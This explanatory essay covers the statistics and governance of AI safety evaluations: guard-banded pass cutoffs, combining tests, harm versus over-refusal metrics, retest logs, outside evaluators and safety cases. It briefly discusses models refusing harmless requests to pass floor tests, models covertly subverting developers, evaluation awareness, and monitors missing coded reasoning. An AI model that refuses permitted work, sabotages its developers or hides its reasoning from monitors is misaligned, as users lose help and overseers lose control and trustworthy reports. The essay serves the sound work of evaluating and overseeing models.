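In the 5-in-500 test, a model passes if its measured rate of unsafe answers is 1 percent or less. With a guard band, it passes only if a model at the limit would be unlikely to do so well. For 95 percent confidence, the evaluator looks for the largest number of unsafe answers, *k*, for which

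$$P(X \le k \mid p = 0.01) \le 0.05$$

With 500 prompts, a model whose true rate of unsafe answers is exactly 1 percent has a 0.66 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of giving none and a 3.32 percent chance of giving exactly one. If the evaluator allows one unsafe answer, the model therefore has a 3.98 percent chance of passing. Allowing two would raise that chance to 12.3 percent, so the evaluator can allow only one.

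This method often fails safe models. A model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 0.5 percent gives no unsafe answers 8.2 percent of the time and exactly one 20.5 percent of the time, so it passes only about 29 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the same method allows up to 12 unsafe answers, and this model passes about 79 percent of the time.

| True unsafe rate | Passes with at most 5 in 500 (no guard band) | Passes with at most 1 in 500 | Passes with at most 12 in 2,000 |
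|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 28.7% | 79% |
| 1% | 61.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 0.05% | under 0.001% |

For a given number of prompts, reducing false passes increases false failures, so only a larger test can reduce both. With about 3,100 prompts, a model at the limit would falsely pass roughly 5 percent of the time, and a model at half the limit would falsely fail about as often. A test that large is practical when a program grades the answers, but not in an uplift trial with ten people in each group.

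A guard band also changes developers' incentives. To have a 95 percent chance of passing the 500-prompt version, a model needs a true rate of about 0.07 percent, which a developer might reach by making the model refuse anything that looks doubtful. With 2,000 prompts, a true rate of 0.38 percent is enough, so the developer of a safe model has a reason to use the larger test. Without a guard band, a developer can improve an unsafe model's chance of passing by using a smaller test.

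The calculation covers only sampling error and assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts are 100 scenarios in five wordings each, a model that treats all five wordings alike and has a true rate of 1 percent passes the 1-in-500 rule 37 percent of the time.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a broader kind of margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer must quantify its safety margin before release, allowing for earlier gaps or limitations in its evaluations and for the risk that its safeguards fail. The Commission considers this chapter relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

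Suppose a developer's past tests caught 80 percent of the unsafe behaviour that later came to light. A measured rate of 0.8 percent would then mean a true rate of 1 percent. After this adjustment, a model tested on 500 prompts at 95 percent confidence would have to give no unsafe answers to pass, and a model with a true rate of 0.5 percent would pass about 13 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure is the weak point, because the developer has to estimate it and benefits from a high estimate.

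### Combining several tests

Using several tests makes a decision less dependent on the faults of any one of them, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator combines them. Take ten independent tests of dangerous capability. Each raises a false alarm for 10 percent of acceptable models and catches 90 percent of models that have the ability it looks for. If a single alarm is enough to fail a model, the share of acceptable models that fail is

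$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

If a model fails only when all ten tests raise an alarm, almost no acceptable model fails, but the tests catch only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of models that are dangerous in all ten ways. An evaluator could instead require some number of alarms between one and ten.

| Alarms needed to fail a model | Acceptable models that fail | Models caught if dangerous in all ten ways | Models caught if dangerous in one way |
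|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 3 | 7% | over 99.9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 10 | almost none | 35% | almost none |

Requiring three to five alarms works very well if the ten tests all measure the same danger, but badly if each measures a different one, because a model that could help only with cyberattacks would usually raise just one or two alarms. Anthropic's old rule for laboratory questions, under which a model had to match humans on all four parts, had the same weakness. Requiring all ten alarms also makes gaming easier, because a developer needs only one low score, which weak elicitation on that test can produce.

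When tests cover different dangers, it is better to let any single alarm count but reduce its consequences. An evaluator could repeat each test that raises an alarm, using new questions, and fail the model only if the alarm recurs. The false-alarm rate for each test then falls from 10 to 1 percent, and the share of acceptable models that fail falls from 65 to 9.6 percent. But each test also catches fewer of the models it should catch, 81 percent instead of 90. This is still retesting after a bad result, but everyone knows the rule and the drop in detection beforehand.

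These figures depend on the tests being independent. Ten tests that share a grading model or the same poor elicitation will tend to make the same errors, and if their results always agree, they provide no more information than one test.

### Counting harmful help and needless refusals

Paired metrics measure how often a model helps with harmful requests and also how often it refuses harmless ones. They address the weakness of floor tests that a model can pass by refusing everything. Suppose three models each face 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests:

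| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 400 | 405 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 25 |

If a model only has to refuse at least 99 percent of harmful requests, A and B both pass, even though A is useless for much ordinary work. If it must also refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless requests, only B passes. The evaluator should not rank the models by total errors, because C would then come first despite giving harmful help three times as often as B. Two limits avoid this, but they give developers two cutoffs to aim for, and someone has to decide how many more refusals of harmless requests to accept in exchange for a stricter limit on harm.

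Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is the fullest recent advice from a developer on safety evaluations. Anthropic uses them to help decide whether a model is ready to release, and warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be, rather than of what the model can do.

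Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on refusals, but Anthropic counts refusing to engage with someone in crisis as a failure (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In biology and cybersecurity, it wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details an attacker would need. Anthropic's earlier guidance for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, also asks researchers to count both kinds of failure and to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

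Someone still has to judge whether a partial answer gives away too much. Companies increasingly use AI models as graders, and Business Standard lists several faults that Anthropic found in them: they may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, or favour models from their own company. A grader might call an answer safe because it includes a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Near a strict limit, small grading errors can change the result. If a grader catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones, a model that gives unsafe answers 0.5 percent of the time will appear to do so about 1.5 percent of the time and fail a 1 percent limit. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI graders against human experts.

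It also recommends judging whole conversations, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. In one example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and fails the tested model if any reply is inappropriate.

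A cutoff designed for single questions needs adjusting for multi-turn conversations. A model with an independent 1 percent chance of an inappropriate reply at each of five turns will fail 4.9 percent of conversations. Simulated users also make results harder to compare, because the conversation can go differently each time and one model may face a more persistent user than another. Anthropic advises developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their testing set-up so that others can reproduce the results.

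Security measures may also make evaluations less realistic. After incidents of its own, Anthropic at least temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That reduces the chance that a test harms outsiders, but a model's behaviour in a closed environment is weaker evidence of what it will do online.

### Graded consequences

When a single cutoff decides whether a model is released, the point that takes a score over the cutoff is very valuable. An evaluator can divide the consequences into smaller steps, so that a slightly worse score leads to slightly stronger safeguards or a slightly smaller release. The basic cutoff model can illustrate the effect of this change. In it, a pass at 80 adds 16 to the payoff, and raising a score by *g* points subtracts 0.2*g*², with four fifths of the increase coming from gaming.

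| Reward | Largest increase in a score | Largest part due to gaming | Total increase, with one model at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 for reaching 80 | 8.9 points | 7.2 points | 40 points |
| 4 each for reaching 65, 70, 75 and 80 | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 40 points |
| 0.8 for each point from 60 to 80 | 2 points | 1.6 points | 40 points |

If models are spread evenly and continuously, as the table assumes, the total increase is the same for all three. Under these assumptions, graded consequences spread the same total amount of gaming among more developers, so no single score overstates a model's safety by as much. The totals would differ with other cost curves. A false pass or a lucky one also does less harm if it moves a model up by only one step.

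However, each step needs its own justification, and developers can aim for each one, as Japanese carmakers did with the steps in their weight-based rules. The method also requires safeguards of different strengths. If the danger is severe and partial safeguards do little to reduce it, a lenient middle step may only make a dangerous release look acceptable.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide steps, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the thresholds could move as safeguards improve. The main criterion for the earliest threshold would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's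 behaviour.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), where the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next, it is

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity suits a graded scale because it changes smoothly. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. They also miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer near a threshold could use reasoning to make its model more capable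 without changing its perplexity. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

### Rules for retests and a log of every run

Publishing a plan before the test makes it harder for the developer to choose a favourable method afterwards. To account for retesting, the plan also has to state how many attempts the developer may make and set a stricter cutoff as that number rises. Under the 1-in-500 rule, a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 4 percent chance of passing once. If ten such checkpoints are each tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 33 percent.

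With only 500 prompts, a stricter limit can't solve this. Even if the evaluator allowed no unsafe answers, at least one of the ten checkpoints would pass 6.4 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the evaluator could keep that chance below 5 percent by allowing 9 unsafe answers per checkpoint instead of 12, but a checkpoint with a true unsafe-answer rate of 0.5 percent would then pass about 46 percent of the time instead of 79 percent. An outsider can do this calculation only if the developer discloses every run, including abandoned ones.

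In AI development, it is often unclear what counts as an attempt. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on the Alignment Forum, nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of Claude 4 during training and used the results to guide further training. He infers that Anthropic follows an unstated rule of training until a checkpoint passes enough tests and then releasing it. Under that rule, the released model will pass most of the tests whether or not training has fixed the underlying problem, so he doubts that the tests would have prevented the release of a misaligned model.

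But a developer that never tested during training would miss problems it could have fixed easily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, in part to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A developer can run tests that guide training as often as it likes if it keeps a separate set of tests for release decisions and limits how often it may use them. The log would then need to list every use of the release tests, along with the version of the model, the prompts left out and the reason for any retest.

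A fixed plan can turn out to be wrong, for example if a bug in the grader marks safe answers as unsafe. The developer shouldn't insist on the result in that case. It can correct the bug, apply the correction to passes as well as fails, and publish the results from before and after. Enforcing the plan is harder. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that outsiders see little of how companies elicit a model's abilities, and that no accountability mechanism shows whether companies have run the evaluations well. Someone with access to the company's systems would have to compare the published log with the company's records.

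### Outside evaluators and who pays them

In New York, manipulation of exam scores disappeared once teachers stopped grading their own school's exams. Some AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators internal access to their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

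OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Depending on the task, the evaluators can see checkpoints, training data, source code and monitoring systems.

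Evaluators who work inside a lab can find retests, dropped prompts and weak elicitation that a published score doesn't show. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. The terms of publication limit what the public learns, however. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

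Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-equivalent access Altman promised. The missing access matters especially for cutoffs, because an evaluator who sees only selected checkpoints can't tell how many others failed.

If a developer pays its evaluator and can choose another one next year, the evaluator also has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody applies pressure. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, but a small nonprofit and a large consulting firm could depend on the same fee to very different degrees. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the field's independence and its science.

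Evaluators could refuse payment from developers and rely on donors, but donors have their own views and may not fund enough staff. A regulator could instead collect fees from all developers and assign an evaluator to each model. Developers could then no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, but they would still control access to their models. The regulator would also have to find qualified people in a field where many experts work, or hope to work, for the companies under review.

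Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own view. This check works regardless of who pays the evaluator. A company would find it harder to benefit from a friendly evaluator if readers could see how thin the investigation was. METR could not fully meet this standard in its own report, where it described its method but did not share its prompts or code.

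### Safety cases and staged reviews

A developer can also replace the cutoff with a safety case, a written argument of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

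A safety case consists of a conclusion, the smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each claim. Apollo's work for OpenAI covers four claims that could be used in one: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Suppose each claim independently has a 95 percent chance of being true. If the conclusion needs all four, the chance that they are all true is about 81 percent. If any one is enough, the chance that all four are false is about 6 in a million. A good safety case has to make clear which claims the conclusion depends on, which are backups, and whether one mistake, such as a monitor missing coded reasoning, could undermine several of them.

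OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides protection into three stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely when its staff begin to use them, and adds protection against misuse for public release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the safety-case process calls for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and that OpenAI accepts slower releases as a result. Staged review lets a company stop early and rely less on any one decision.

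OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also gives an empirical reason not to rely on a fixed score. It reports that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Researchers would expect the opposite if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models. But it did not accurately measure how often models respected warnings in real use, and a fixed cutoff depends on that rate. OpenAI combines test scores with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave.

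The main objection to relying on judgement is that it is harder to audit than a number. Anyone can see whether a score is over a published limit, but a reader of a safety case has to assess every step, and the company chose those steps. The company can also give less weight to unfavourable evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This divides responsibility inside the company but doesn't let outsiders check the judgement. Cotra considers companies' claims about loss of control too general to verify or disprove, and thinks companies need to produce much more evidence before anyone can audit a safety case properly.

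Outsiders have nonetheless found specific faults in written arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, disputed parts of the reasoning, and recommended a closer look at evaluation awareness and hidden reasoning. After METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey on automated research, Anthropic planned changes to that section of its risk report. METR took the planned changes into account in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence, though it kept its objection about research speeding up without full automation. A score alone, such as 0.6124, would have given METR much less to examine.

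These reviews did not delay the model. METR's original review of the automated-research section covered the report as it stood on 27 April 2026, at least eight weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, on a schedule that doesn't match its releases. Separating the report from the release could make its writers more candid, since they have less to gain from a favourable conclusion. But people may then discover a serious flaw only after the model is in use.
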